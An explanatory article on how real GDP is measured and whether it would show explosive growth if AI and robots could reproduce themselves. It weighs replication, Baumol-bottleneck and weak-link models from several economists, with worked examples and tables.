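# Would measured GDP show explosive growth if AI and robots could reproduce themselves?

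## How real GDP growth is calculated and why it may not follow physical output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces for final use over some period, usually a quarter or a year. Real GDP growth is the change in GDP after removing the effect of price changes. When people say that an economy grew by 2% last year, they nearly always mean real GDP growth.

Forecasters also tend to use real GDP growth when they argue about advanced AI. A common forecast is that if robots and AI systems could do everything human workers do, including building more robots and computers, output would no longer depend on the number of human workers, and growth would jump from a few percent a year to 30% or more.

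If AI and robots could reproduce themselves, physical output might well grow explosively, but real GDP would not necessarily follow. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of many different goods, weighted by spending, and the weights change over time. Suppose that robots and the goods they make double every year, while everything else, such as live concerts and houses near a good beach, grows by 1%. Measured GDP growth could then be close to 100%, close to 1%, or anywhere in between, depending on how people shift their spending as the machine-made goods get cheaper. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026), a researcher at the AI research group Epoch AI, argues that self-replicating, general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

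### What GDP counts

The US figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA, which adds up spending of four kinds:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Consumption is what households buy. Investment is what businesses spend on buildings, equipment, software and research, plus new housing and any change in inventories. Government spending includes public services and public investment. Net exports are exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the other items include foreign-made goods. For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel, so only consumption, investment and government spending remain.

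GDP counts only sales to final users. In BEA's example, a tire plant sells tires to a car plant, which then sells a car whose price already includes the tires. Adding both sales would count the tires twice, so GDP excludes the sale of the tires, which are an intermediate input. In 2012, the gross output of all US industries, which includes this double counting, was $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion.

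In a robot economy, mines, smelters, motor factories and chip plants could multiply their sales to one another many times over without adding to GDP until their output became something a final user buys. A robot that a factory buys and keeps for years counts as a final purchase, because it is investment, even if its only job is to build other robots. An AI service that the factory buys and uses up in production would instead net out as an intermediate input. GDP therefore includes machines that make machines, but how much weight they have in it is an open question.

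### Growth as an average of different goods

There is no natural unit in which to add haircuts to robots. The standard solution is to average their growth rates, weighting each good by its spending share, the fraction of all spending on final output that goes to it:

real GDP growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here g₁ is the growth in the quantity of good 1, s₁ is its spending share, and the shares add up to one. If a good takes 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity raises real GDP by 0.2%. Trammell writes the formula for consumption goods, but the same weighting applies to all final output.

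The usual argument for weighting each good's growth by its share of spending is that people buy a good until one more unit is worth about its price. If a good takes 20% of spending, 1% more of it is then worth about 0.2% of total spending to its buyers. This is a sensible way to value small changes at today's prices, but it does not extend to a thousandfold increase, because the value of another unit can fall almost to zero as the quantity grows.

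Real GDP growth is a weighted average of the growth rates of individual goods, so if every good grew at the same rate, real GDP would grow at that rate whatever the weights were. For example, if concerts, beach houses, robots, bread and everything else in an economy doubled every year, real GDP would grow by 100% a year. Real GDP and physical output diverge only when some goods grow much faster than others.

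Statisticians seldom count units directly. For most categories, BEA divides spending by a price index, called the deflator (*Estimating Methods*, 2023). The index is set to 100 in a reference year, so if spending is $14 and the index is 112, real output is $12.50 at reference-year prices.

Spending shares change from year to year, and the choice of which year's shares to use can greatly affect measured growth. In an example from BEA, a country goes from producing 10 apples and 30 oranges to producing 20 of each. In the first year, apples cost 20 cents and oranges 10 cents, so apples make up 40% of spending. With those weights, growth is 40% of +100% plus 60% of −33%, or 20%. At second-year prices, when apples cost 25 cents and oranges 20, the same change in quantities amounts to only 6% growth, because oranges, whose quantity fell, have become more expensive relative to apples. BEA takes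 the geometric mean of the two indexes, known as the Fisher formula, and gets 12.7%. It repeats this for every pair of neighboring years and multiplies the results together to get long-run growth. This procedure is called chain-weighting, and it keeps the weights recent.

Before 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. This overstated growth in the years after the base year. Buyers shift towards goods that have become cheaper, so the quantities that rise most tend to be those of goods whose prices have fallen, and the old, higher prices give those goods too much weight. This was already a problem with computers. Self-reproducing robots would come to dominate the statistic, because a good whose quantity doubles every year while its price is held fixed eventually outweighs everything else. Trammell is critical of real GDP but still opposes a return to the old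 method. He imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. Growth measured at the old price of juice would be enormous, but little would have changed except that people at the beach would have free juice.

The growth formula weights goods by their shares of spending at current prices. BEA also publishes output in "chained dollars", which are adjusted for inflation, but warns that these overstate the importance of computers and similar goods whose output grows fast while their prices fall sharply. A robot industry could therefore be enormous in chained dollars and still have a small weight in GDP growth.

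### Machines that make more machines

The forecast of very fast growth depends on self-reproducing capital, meaning machines, including computers running AI, that can make more of themselves with no human labor anywhere in the supply chain. A robot factory that still needs human miners, truckers or chip engineers does not qualify.

Full automation, in which machines can do every task that people do in production, is a stronger condition than self-replication. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, consider an economy in which machines replicate freely but making consumer goods still requires human workers, for whom machines are poor substitutes. The stock of machines grows rapidly, but consumption can grow only about as fast as technology makes those workers more productive. If machines are good substitutes for labor in all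 kinds of production, consumption growth accelerates too.

Suppose there are K robots, each able to build A new robots a year if it does nothing else, and they spend a fraction s of their effort building robots. They build sAK robots a year, so the robot population grows at the rate sA, or sA − d if a fraction d wears out each year. With A = 2, half of the effort going into new robots and no wear, the population grows by 100% a year. This growth requires no new inventions, but inventions that raise A would increase the growth rate. Today's economy cannot grow this way because one of its main inputs is people, whom factories cannot produce, so extra machines would sit idle without enough workers to run them.

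*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, started with US input-output tables, which record what each of some 400 industries buys from the others. Binder then added data on the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

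*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a more technical account of the calculation, in steps. With plants staffed around the clock and labor entirely free, the growth rate is 0.85 a year with continuous compounding, a doubling time of under ten months. Including the cost of the robots and computers that replace the workers lowers the rate to 0.79. Higher mining and energy costs bring it to 0.70, and construction delays to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. These rates assume that the economy reinvests its entire output. If people consume a good part of it, as in one standard model of saving, the rate falls to 0.32, or nearly 40% growth a year, and the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years.

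These rates assume that every sector grows in the same proportion, which is why a single number can describe the growth. Actual economies would not keep those proportions, at least at first, and the calculation does not specify what people would buy or at what prices. Binder explicitly declines to convert the result into GDP, arguing that an industrial explosion would upend the prices on which any conversion relies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also distinguishes industrial expansion from GDP, and adds that a large number of new kinds of product could make GDP ambiguous while physical growth stayed comparatively easy to measure.

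Others do forecast GDP, and they usually set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines it as more than 30% annual growth in gross world product, the GDP of the whole world, which is roughly ten times the current rate. An economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double, while one growing at 30% takes a little over two and a half. Twenty-five years of 30% growth would multiply output about 700 times, which Trammell describes as in some sense a larger gap than that between subsistence and a middle-class life today.

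Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tighten the definition in two ways. First, world output in a year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound after a disaster does not count. Second, "output" means the figure that statistical agencies would publish, provided they work at least as well as those of today's leading economies and include new products in the data. Under this second condition, explosive growth depends on the weighted average and its changing weights, so a doubling of the robot stock is not enough to qualify.

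### How the weights respond to abundance

When a good becomes abundant, its price falls and people buy more of it, so its share of spending can rise or fall. The direction depends on the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods as relative prices change. If machine-made goods become 1% cheaper relative to everything else, people buy about e% more of them relative to everything else.

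Turned around, the definition says how far the price must fall for people to buy a larger quantity:

relative price ∝ (relative quantity)^(−1/e)

Spending is price times quantity, so multiplying both sides by relative quantity gives the rule for spending shares:

relative spending ∝ (relative quantity)^((e−1)/e)

When e is above one, the exponent is positive and a good that becomes abundant gains spending share. Economists call such goods gross substitutes. When e is below one, the exponent is negative and the good loses share. Such goods are gross complements, with left and right shoes as the extreme case. When e is exactly one, the exponent is zero and the shares stay constant. Trammell and Korinek use the same expression, (e−1)/e, for substitution between machines and workers in production. The algebra is the same for goods in a shopping basket, but the two elasticities are separate quantities.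 Robots could be perfect substitutes for factory workers while the goods they make remained poor substitutes for a house by the sea.

An example shows how much hangs on e. Let machine-made goods start at 10% of spending and double in quantity every year, while the rest grows by 1%. In the first year, weighting by the shares at the start of the year, growth is

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 1% = 10.9%

Subsequent growth depends on the elasticity. With e = 1, each doubling of machine-made goods roughly halves their relative price, so their share of spending stays at 10% and growth stays at 10.9% indefinitely. With e = 0.5, each doubling cuts the relative price to about a quarter, so relative spending on these goods halves every year. With e = 2, the relative price falls by less than a third each year, and relative spending rises by about 40%.

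| Elasticity e | Machine share after 5 years | Growth in the following year | Machine share after 10 years | Growth in the following year | Real GDP after 10 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.35 |
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10% | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 38% | 39% | 77% | 77% | 22 |

The physical economy is identical in every row. After ten years it makes 1,024 times as many machine-made goods as it did at the start and about 10% more of everything else. Real GDP has risen by a third in one case and 22-fold in another, purely because buyers value the extra goods differently. Growth passes the 30% threshold only with e = 2, in the fifth year, and then keeps rising towards 100%. With e = 0.5 it falls towards 1%, the growth rate of the slow goods.

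If machine-made goods began at 1% of spending instead of 10%, growth with e = 2 would follow the same path seven years later and still end near 100%. The choice of index formula also makes little difference. Under BEA's method, which also uses prices from the end of the year, first-year growth would be between 7% and 10% in the three cases, because machine-made goods are already cheaper by then. With e = 1, the constant rate would be 8.6% instead of 10.9%. The other two paths would still approach 1% and 100%.

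More seriously, the example holds e fixed while quantities grow a thousandfold. Nobody has observed how people spend in such a world, so an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes may not apply. Trammell says he has no idea how people that rich would weigh more variety against more of the same. The example also simplifies by dividing goods into just two groups. When e = 0.5, the slow group alone holds down measured growth, so the result depends heavily on whether full automation would leave any slow group, and on whether new goods would keep forming one.

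Economists and AI forecasters who accept that machines might reproduce themselves hold three main positions on what would happen to measured GDP growth. The first is that it would explode, because machines able to replace people throughout the economy would multiply nearly everything that people buy. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this plausible though far from certain. The second is that slow-growing bottleneck sectors would come to dominate the average, because spending shifts towards whatever stays scarce (the Baumol effect) and each sector's growth is weighted by its share of spending. The third, which Trammell has done most to develop, is that the outcome would depend on a stream of new goods, which could hold measured growth down or keep it up even after machines can make everything.

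## The case that measured growth would explode

Measured growth would explode if machines multiplied very fast and the goods people buy multiplied along with them. Most writing on explosive growth focuses on the machines, where the case is strong. Economists have paid less attention to the goods, partly because their standard models contain only one good, so no good can grow more slowly than the average.

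### Replication without inventions

In the replication model, the economy produces a single good that can be used as a robot or consumed. Each robot can build A robots a year, so K robots produce a total output of AK. If a share s of output is reinvested and a fraction d of the robots wears out each year, the stock of robots grows at the rate sA − d. While s and A stay constant, investment, consumption and GDP all grow as fast as the stock of robots.

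Growth could reach 30% a year even if robots took months to copy themselves. Binder estimates that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, which leaves a fifth for investment. If that split continued and 10% of robots wore out each year, 30% growth would require A = 2, meaning that a robot could build another in six months of full-time work. If people invested half of output instead, a robot could take 15 months to build another and growth would still reach 30%.

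Inventions that raise A make growth accelerate. At a steady 30% a year, output would grow 14-fold in ten years. If A also rose by 10% a year, output would grow about 180-fold over the same decade, and the robot stock would be growing by 94% a year at the end of it.

Trammell and Korinek put people back into the model. While production still needs workers, growth depends on making them more productive, which rich countries have done at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If machines could do everything workers do, output would instead be a sum:

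Y = AK + BL

Here L is the number of workers and B is what each produces. The number of workers no longer limits growth, because AK can grow without them. Suppose machines start out producing 1% as much as people do, their output grows by 40% a year, and people's output grows by 2%. Total output then grows by 2.4% in the first year. Its growth rate reaches 21% after about 14 years, when machines produce as much as people, and then approaches 40%.

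A slow start of this kind would be easy to miss. Trammell and Korinek report that economic growth is not rising, that information technology's share of the capital stock is not rising sharply, and that machines and workers still behave as complements. These findings are evidence that the explosion has not begun, but they are little evidence of what would happen after full automation, because in the models growth stays ordinary until machines can substitute for workers.

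One objection is that people might stop saving once they were rich. In the standard theory of saving, consumption grows at the rate

(r − δ)/η

where r is the return on investment, δ is people's impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Self-reproducing machines push r up to the rate at which machines can copy themselves. Trammell and Korinek show that, if A keeps rising, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating as long as η stays bounded. Growth could stay moderate if η rose without limit as people got richer, and rose quickly enough. In plain terms, very rich people would have to become almost completely unwilling to wait for more.

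Land and raw materials are a more obvious obstacle, because robots cannot copy them. In the model Trammell and Korinek use to study this limit, steady growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today those inputs include labor and take about 67% of income, so 2% growth requires technological progress of about 1.3% a year. After full automation, only natural resources would remain in that group. Their share would be about 5%, and the same technological progress would sustain growth of about 27%. Growth would therefore be steady instead of accelerating, at a rate just under the usual threshold for an explosion.

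That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else. If machines were poorer substitutes for resources, resources' share of income would rise and growth would eventually slow. Trammell and Korinek expect this to take a long time, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight.

### Automated research and the price of an AI worker

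Erdil and Besiroglu describe three routes to explosive growth, and the fastest is through research. Doubling every physical input should roughly double output, since one could build a second copy of every factory. A larger economy can also pay for more research, which raises the productivity of all the factories. Doubling inputs then more than doubles output, and the growth rate rises as the economy expands. Growth doesn't accelerate this way today because higher output does not produce more people.

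New ideas get harder to find, which weakens the feedback. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. With that figure, growth still accelerates if a 1% increase in all the inputs that can be accumulated raises output by at least 0.68%. Copying whole factories would raise output by 1% for each 1% increase in inputs, so growth could accelerate even if some inputs stayed fixed.

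Automating research alone is less certain to cause explosive growth. Using much the same estimate, Trammell and Korinek find that automated research would not sustain even exponential growth if the human population were constant and production still needed people. The explosive forecast therefore depends mainly on automating production, though automated research would make growth faster.

The second route assumes no technological progress at all and asks only how cheap an AI worker would have to be. In the model of Erdil and Besiroglu, people invest a fraction s of output in AI workers and ordinary capital, and growth exceeds 30% a year if

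cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the hardware prices they used, this much computing power cost about $15,000. The condition then holds if people save at least 20% of output, which is normal for Western countries and low by East Asian standards. If hardware wore out at 30% a year, people would need to save about 40%.

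The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, it would cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices if people rushed to build AI workers. But Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so falling prices would offset a tenfold error in less than a decade.

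The third route is a single large jump in output. If AI cheaply automated 90% of tasks, people could move to the remaining 10%, and output could rise about 100-fold even with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Growth would average about 30% a year or more if this took less than 18 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments. The calculation treats AI's output on automated tasks as practically unlimited, and nobody knows what fraction of tasks would resist automation. The jump could also take too many years for growth to become explosive.

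### When compute does all the essential work

A model with only one good cannot show what happens when some kinds of work are harder to automate than others. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with many kinds of work. People can do all of them, and so can computers with enough computing power, or compute. For physical work, the computers control machines, and compute also includes other inputs, such as energy.

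Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the quantity of that work or the value of a little more of it. Likely examples are food and energy production, logistics and science. All other work is supplementary. This may include hospitality, design and crafts, since people would miss them but the economy could keep growing without more of them.

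Suppose that compute keeps growing and that only people do some bottleneck job. Everything else becomes plentiful, so an extra hour of that job becomes more and more valuable, until it is worth spending the compute to automate it, however much that takes. Every bottleneck job goes the same way. Once they are all automated, output becomes linear in compute:

output = a × (compute + the compute that would replace the people still competing with machines) + a limited contribution from people doing supplementary work

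The constant a is the output from one more unit of compute. The human terms are bounded, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute. Labor's share of income falls towards zero, but people still earn wages because their work saves compute.

The theorem does not specify how fast compute would grow. Restrepo cites figures showing that the world's computing capacity rose about 1,000-fold between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year. GDP growth at that rate would almost count as explosive. But people built those computers in an economy that mostly made other things. Forecasting growth requires knowing how fast a fully automated economy could produce its own equipment.

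Restrepo also assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human, even in therapy or medicine. Restrepo asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if a tireless machine matched the best therapists in the world. If they would, and if such services were bottlenecks, output could not grow as fast as compute.

### How fast US industry could copy itself

The input-output study estimates the replication rate from data on actual industries. For each industry, *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out a balance:

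output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

Binder fills in the balance from US data, sets consumption to zero and uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method to solve for the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together.

In an invented example with one industry, each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of inputs and requires 80 cents of capital, of which 8 cents wears out each year. That leaves 42 cents of each dollar for new capital. Since each extra dollar of annual output needs 80 cents of capital, the industry can grow by 42/80, or about 52% a year.

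Because the calculation covers hundreds of industries, it also shows which mix of industries grows fastest. That mix is very different from today's, with machinery rising from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Robots and data centers together make up only about 2%, because most of the capital is ordinary industrial plant.

The main estimate, a growth rate of 0.59 a year, assumes round-the-clock staffing. At today's operating hours the rate would be 0.45, and if plants never stopped it would be 0.95. The estimate also assumes that robot bodies cost $30,000, which a robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker day and night would earn back in about six weeks. If robots and the necessary compute were ten times as expensive, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, before accounting for mining costs and construction delays, but the economy would still double every year and a half.

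Depreciation is a possible weak point in the calculation. The official rates come from the ages at which firms retire their equipment, so a machine is assumed to lose the same fraction of its value each year whether it runs for eight hours a day or 24. This overstates growth when plants run around the clock. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with round-the-clock staffing and about nine points lower with no downtime. However, official depreciation also includes obsolescence, which would not occur in an economy with fixed technology, and this partly offsets the error.

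Construction delays matter more. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials that sit in an unfinished factory for two years could otherwise have multiplied more than fourfold. Slower growth reduces this loss, so Binder looks for the growth rate that is consistent with the loss it implies. The main estimate uses average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Raising these to six months and two years would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, before any increase in mining costs. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so the shorter delays are at least possible with present methods.

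People would also consume some of the output. If they reinvested half, Binder estimates that the economy and the flow of consumer goods would both double every 20 months. That is somewhat faster than the 2.2 years under the standard model of saving.

All these rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the United States does not have. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, a growth rate of only 19% a year, and two more years to double again. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder about the study, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, since the study assumes full automation and does not model how governments would react.

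Slow adoption would delay rapid growth but need not prevent it. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham imagines that potential output doubles every year while actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. At that rate, closing half of a fixed gap would take 20 years. After five years, potential output has grown 32-fold and actual output nearly threefold. From then on, actual output grows almost as fast as potential output, because the gap keeps doubling and so does the amount closed each year.

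### From more machines to higher GDP

To get a forecast of GDP from this, suppose that machines make everything and production methods stay the same. Each good then takes a constant amount of machine time to make, so relative prices are constant too. If people keep reinvesting the same share of their income and dividing the rest among goods in the same proportions, the quantity of every final good grows at the same rate as the stock of machines. Real GDP then grows at that rate under any index, because the weights make no difference when all quantities grow at the same rate.

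Uneven technological progress would not keep measured growth low either. Suppose robots improved much faster at making shoes than at cleaning houses. Shoes would become cheap, and spending might shift towards cleaning. But robots also do the cleaning, so if a constant fraction of them did it, the amount of cleaning would still grow at least as fast as the number of robots. Measured growth would stay low only if people wanted something that additional machines could not supply, or that people chose not to let them supply. This is why those who expect an explosion place so much emphasis on complete automation.

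The weaker step is the assumption that people keep dividing their spending in the same proportions. Economists call such tastes homothetic. Trammell shows that if everyone has the same homothetic tastes, consumption growth, measured continuously, exactly matches the growth of an index of people's wellbeing, and the order in which goods become abundant doesn't affect the total.

Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this property when they consider goods that people want only from other people. They think such goods might account for 5% to 10% of current tasks, with an elasticity of about 0.7 between them and everything else. Automating the rest would then multiply GDP by 1,000 to 10,000, or slightly more. A 1,000-fold increase over 26 years averages 30% a year. With a quarter of tasks reserved for people and an elasticity of one-third, GDP would rise only eightfold, which would still be explosive if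 it happened within about eight years. The larger figures depend heavily on the elasticity staying constant as machine-made goods become practically unlimited.

Actual tastes are not homothetic. A starving person spends a much larger share of income on basic calories than a billionaire does. As people became richer, they would shift their spending towards different goods. Trammell points out that this could raise or lower measured growth, depending on how quickly the machines that make those goods replicate.

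Counting robots as extra people raises a related difficulty. When a country's population doubles, GDP can double because twice as many people buy the same things. Robots do not buy anything for themselves, so if they double output, the existing people must each consume twice as much or invest the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth harder, but reply that the richest people in any country already consume far more than the average, and that raising everyone to that level would require no new products.

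That reply works well for the early years. Binder estimates that giving the whole world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output would grow tenfold in about nine years at 30% a year, or in a little over three years if it doubled annually. People can spend much more than that living standard requires, as billionaires do, but it is hard to infer from their spending what would happen if everyone had a billionaire's income, because much of what they buy is other people's time or a scarce location.

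### Octopuses and a compressed millennium

The input-output study holds technology fixed, so it gives no upper limit on the rate of replication. Trammell uses biology to estimate how high that limit might be. Some intelligent animals, such as octopuses, can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, or double every 20 days. Trammell treats this as a lower bound on what robots could eventually achieve, because natural selection did not maximize the rate and because each octopus egg has to build an entire animal by itself, while robots could divide the work among specialized factories.

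The octopus example is convincing evidence that matter can copy itself quickly, but it is weaker as a forecast of GDP. An octopus eats food that other organisms have already assembled, whereas a robot economy would have to mine, refine and power everything itself. The rate also could not last. A one-ton robot multiplying 250,000-fold a year would have descendants weighing about two-thirds as much as Earth after four years. But Trammell requires a peak growth rate to last only long enough for output to grow tenfold, which would take less than ten weeks at this speed.

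The larger problem, which affects the replication model generally, is that octopuses make only more octopuses. If robots multiplied at that rate, GDP would grow equally fast only if everything else people bought kept up. Trammell says explicitly that this step relies on homothetic tastes, meaning that at given prices people buy goods in the same proportions as they get richer.

Trammell's other argument does not need that assumption. If machines could do everything people do, 100 times as fast, the inventions, products and social changes of the next thousand years could arrive in the next ten. Measured growth has continued as tastes have changed and new goods have appeared. At 2% a year, output grows about sevenfold in a century, so if a century of history fitted into each calendar year, measured GDP would grow by more than 600% a year.

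The arithmetic assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at 2% for a thousand years, and nobody knows whether it would have. Some development also has to happen in sequence. A faster scientist still has to wait for a crop to ripen or a patient to recover, and a million scientists cannot run the second experiment before they know the result of the first. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which such limits cap technological progress however many researchers there are. If important steps faced these limits, machines could fill the world with copies of one generation of robots and run short of resources before designing the next.

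Machines might change the course of history as well as speed it up. They could introduce new goods faster than they increased the output of each existing good. Trammell notes that people might then be better off than in the ordinary millennium, even though measured growth was slower.

Trammell still thinks growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate is a natural central case for a fully automated world, but the middle 50% of Trammell's range for the peak runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as at least 30% a year. They think it has about a 50% chance of happening this century if AI can do most or all human work, and they consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

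## The case that bottleneck sectors would hold measured growth down

Measured growth might not explode if some of what people buy stayed scarce and had no substitute. As machine-made goods became cheap, people would spend a growing share of their income on the scarce goods. Measured growth averages the growth of different goods, weighted by spending, so it would move toward the slow growth of the scarce ones. This is the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967.

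Baumol argued that rising productivity in one sector pushes up wages in others. Suppose shoe factories double both output per worker and pay. Barbers work no faster, but barbershops have to raise pay too, or the barbers will leave for the factories. Haircuts become more expensive relative to shoes. If people keep buying haircuts, a growing share of spending and workers goes to barbershops.

In the extreme case, people want exactly one pair of shoes with every haircut. Suppose half the workers make shoes and half cut hair. If machines take over shoemaking completely, the shoemakers can become barbers, and the economy produces twice as many haircuts and twice as many shoes. Growth then stops, however much better the shoe machines become.

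Agriculture has followed this pattern, and so has manufacturing in many countries. Their productivity rose quickly and their share of GDP shrank. Computers are a less clear case. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, the growth economist Jones (2026) points out that people can now carry 100 million times as many transistors in a pocket as in the early 1970s, while information technology has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% of US output since the 1980s. Jones interprets this as falling prices outweighing rising quantities. But so steady a share is closer to what an elasticity of one would produce. With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold rise in relative quantity would have cut relative spending a thousandfold. Computers probably kept their share because people kept finding new uses for them.

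### Automation in a race with falling prices

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build the Baumol effect into a model of AI. Their economy makes many goods that are poor substitutes for one another. People make each good by hand until someone automates it, and machines make it from then on. If machines make a fraction β of the goods, and there are K machines and L workers, then

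spending on automated goods ÷ spending on the rest = (β/(1 − β))^(1/e) × (K/L)^((e−1)/e)

Automating more goods raises the first term. Adding machines lowers the second, because e is below one. Suppose e is 0.5 and machines make half of all goods. If the number of machines per worker then doubles, machines would have to make almost 59% of goods to keep the same share of spending. Aghion and colleagues describe this as a race between the two effects, and say that economists don't know enough about how automation proceeds to predict which will be larger.

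Growth can be steady throughout the race. Suppose that every year people automate a fixed fraction θ of the goods that are still handmade. Workers crowd into the remaining goods, and without other technological progress growth settles at

growth = θ/(1 − e)

With e = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining goods each year gives 2% growth, much like recent history. Growth of 30% would require automating 15% of them each year, as well as machines that could multiply at least that fast. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the economy gets ever closer to complete automation, yet only about a third of income goes to machines and the rest to people.

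That result depends on some goods always being made by hand. If β reaches one and none are left, the economy becomes that of the replication model. So Aghion and colleagues give a reason to expect ordinary growth during a long approach to full automation, but no reason to expect it afterwards. The same goes for research, where they show that a few steps only people can do might prevent an explosion.

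### Weak links in production

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks. Each task is a weak link, meaning that no amount of the others can make up for too little of it. Within a task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Because this elasticity describes steps in production, it is only indirect evidence about how people would divide their spending between finished goods.

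Jones and Tonetti first use US industry data to identify the sources of past growth. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same rate, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. By their measure, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%.

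For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines were doing in different years, a measurement they themselves call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on machines' advantage in the private sector would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The projections depend on this measurement, though the general idea of weak links does not.

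In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth funds research, which improves machines, which leads to more automation and more growth. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private sector, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

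Jones later presented a revised version in which growth on the faster path reaches 13% by 2040. A blog post written in reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

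Long-run growth in the model depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes, and on the computer-industry path the model's income becomes infinite before 2060. At the private sector's pace, nobody could use growth data to distinguish between these two outcomes for the next 75 years.

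In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. At the private sector's pace, growth would then climb very slowly towards 19% a year. That figure depends heavily on the feedback strength, which is 0.95 here. A strength of 0.90 would give 9%, and a strength of 1 would be enough for explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti give reasons to expect a slow approach to full automation, but their model produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. They are therefore much less opposed to the explosive forecast than their subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, suggests.

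### A ceiling on total output

For bottlenecks to matter after full automation, they have to be things that machines cannot multiply. Jones and Tonetti derive a formula that shows how much such things could hold back. Suppose that one part of the economy stays fixed while the quantity of everything else becomes unlimited. If the fixed part takes a fraction b of spending at the start, total output can rise to at most

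(1/b)^(e/(1−e))

times its initial level. Software is about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited software would therefore raise GDP by about 2% with e = 0.5, and by less than 1% with e = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI could take over cognitive work worth a third of GDP. An unlimited amount of it would raise GDP by 50% with e = 0.5, and by less than 20% with e = 0.3.

Suppose that machines can make nearly everything, and that goods in fixed supply take only 10% of spending. With e = 0.5, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise total output tenfold. Growth would average about 26% a year if that took ten years, which is close to the usual threshold for explosive growth, but less than 5% if it took fifty.

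| Initial spending share of goods in fixed supply | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.7 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7-fold | 100-fold | 46,000-fold | 10¹⁸-fold |
| 10% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 215-fold | a billionfold |
| 30% | 1.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 17-fold | 51,000-fold |

The elasticity of substitution matters more than the initial share. If the elasticity is one or more, there is no ceiling on output. If it is below one, the height of the ceiling matters. A billionfold ceiling would not prevent explosive growth over any period worth forecasting, but a 2.7-fold ceiling would allow less than four years of growth at 30% a year.

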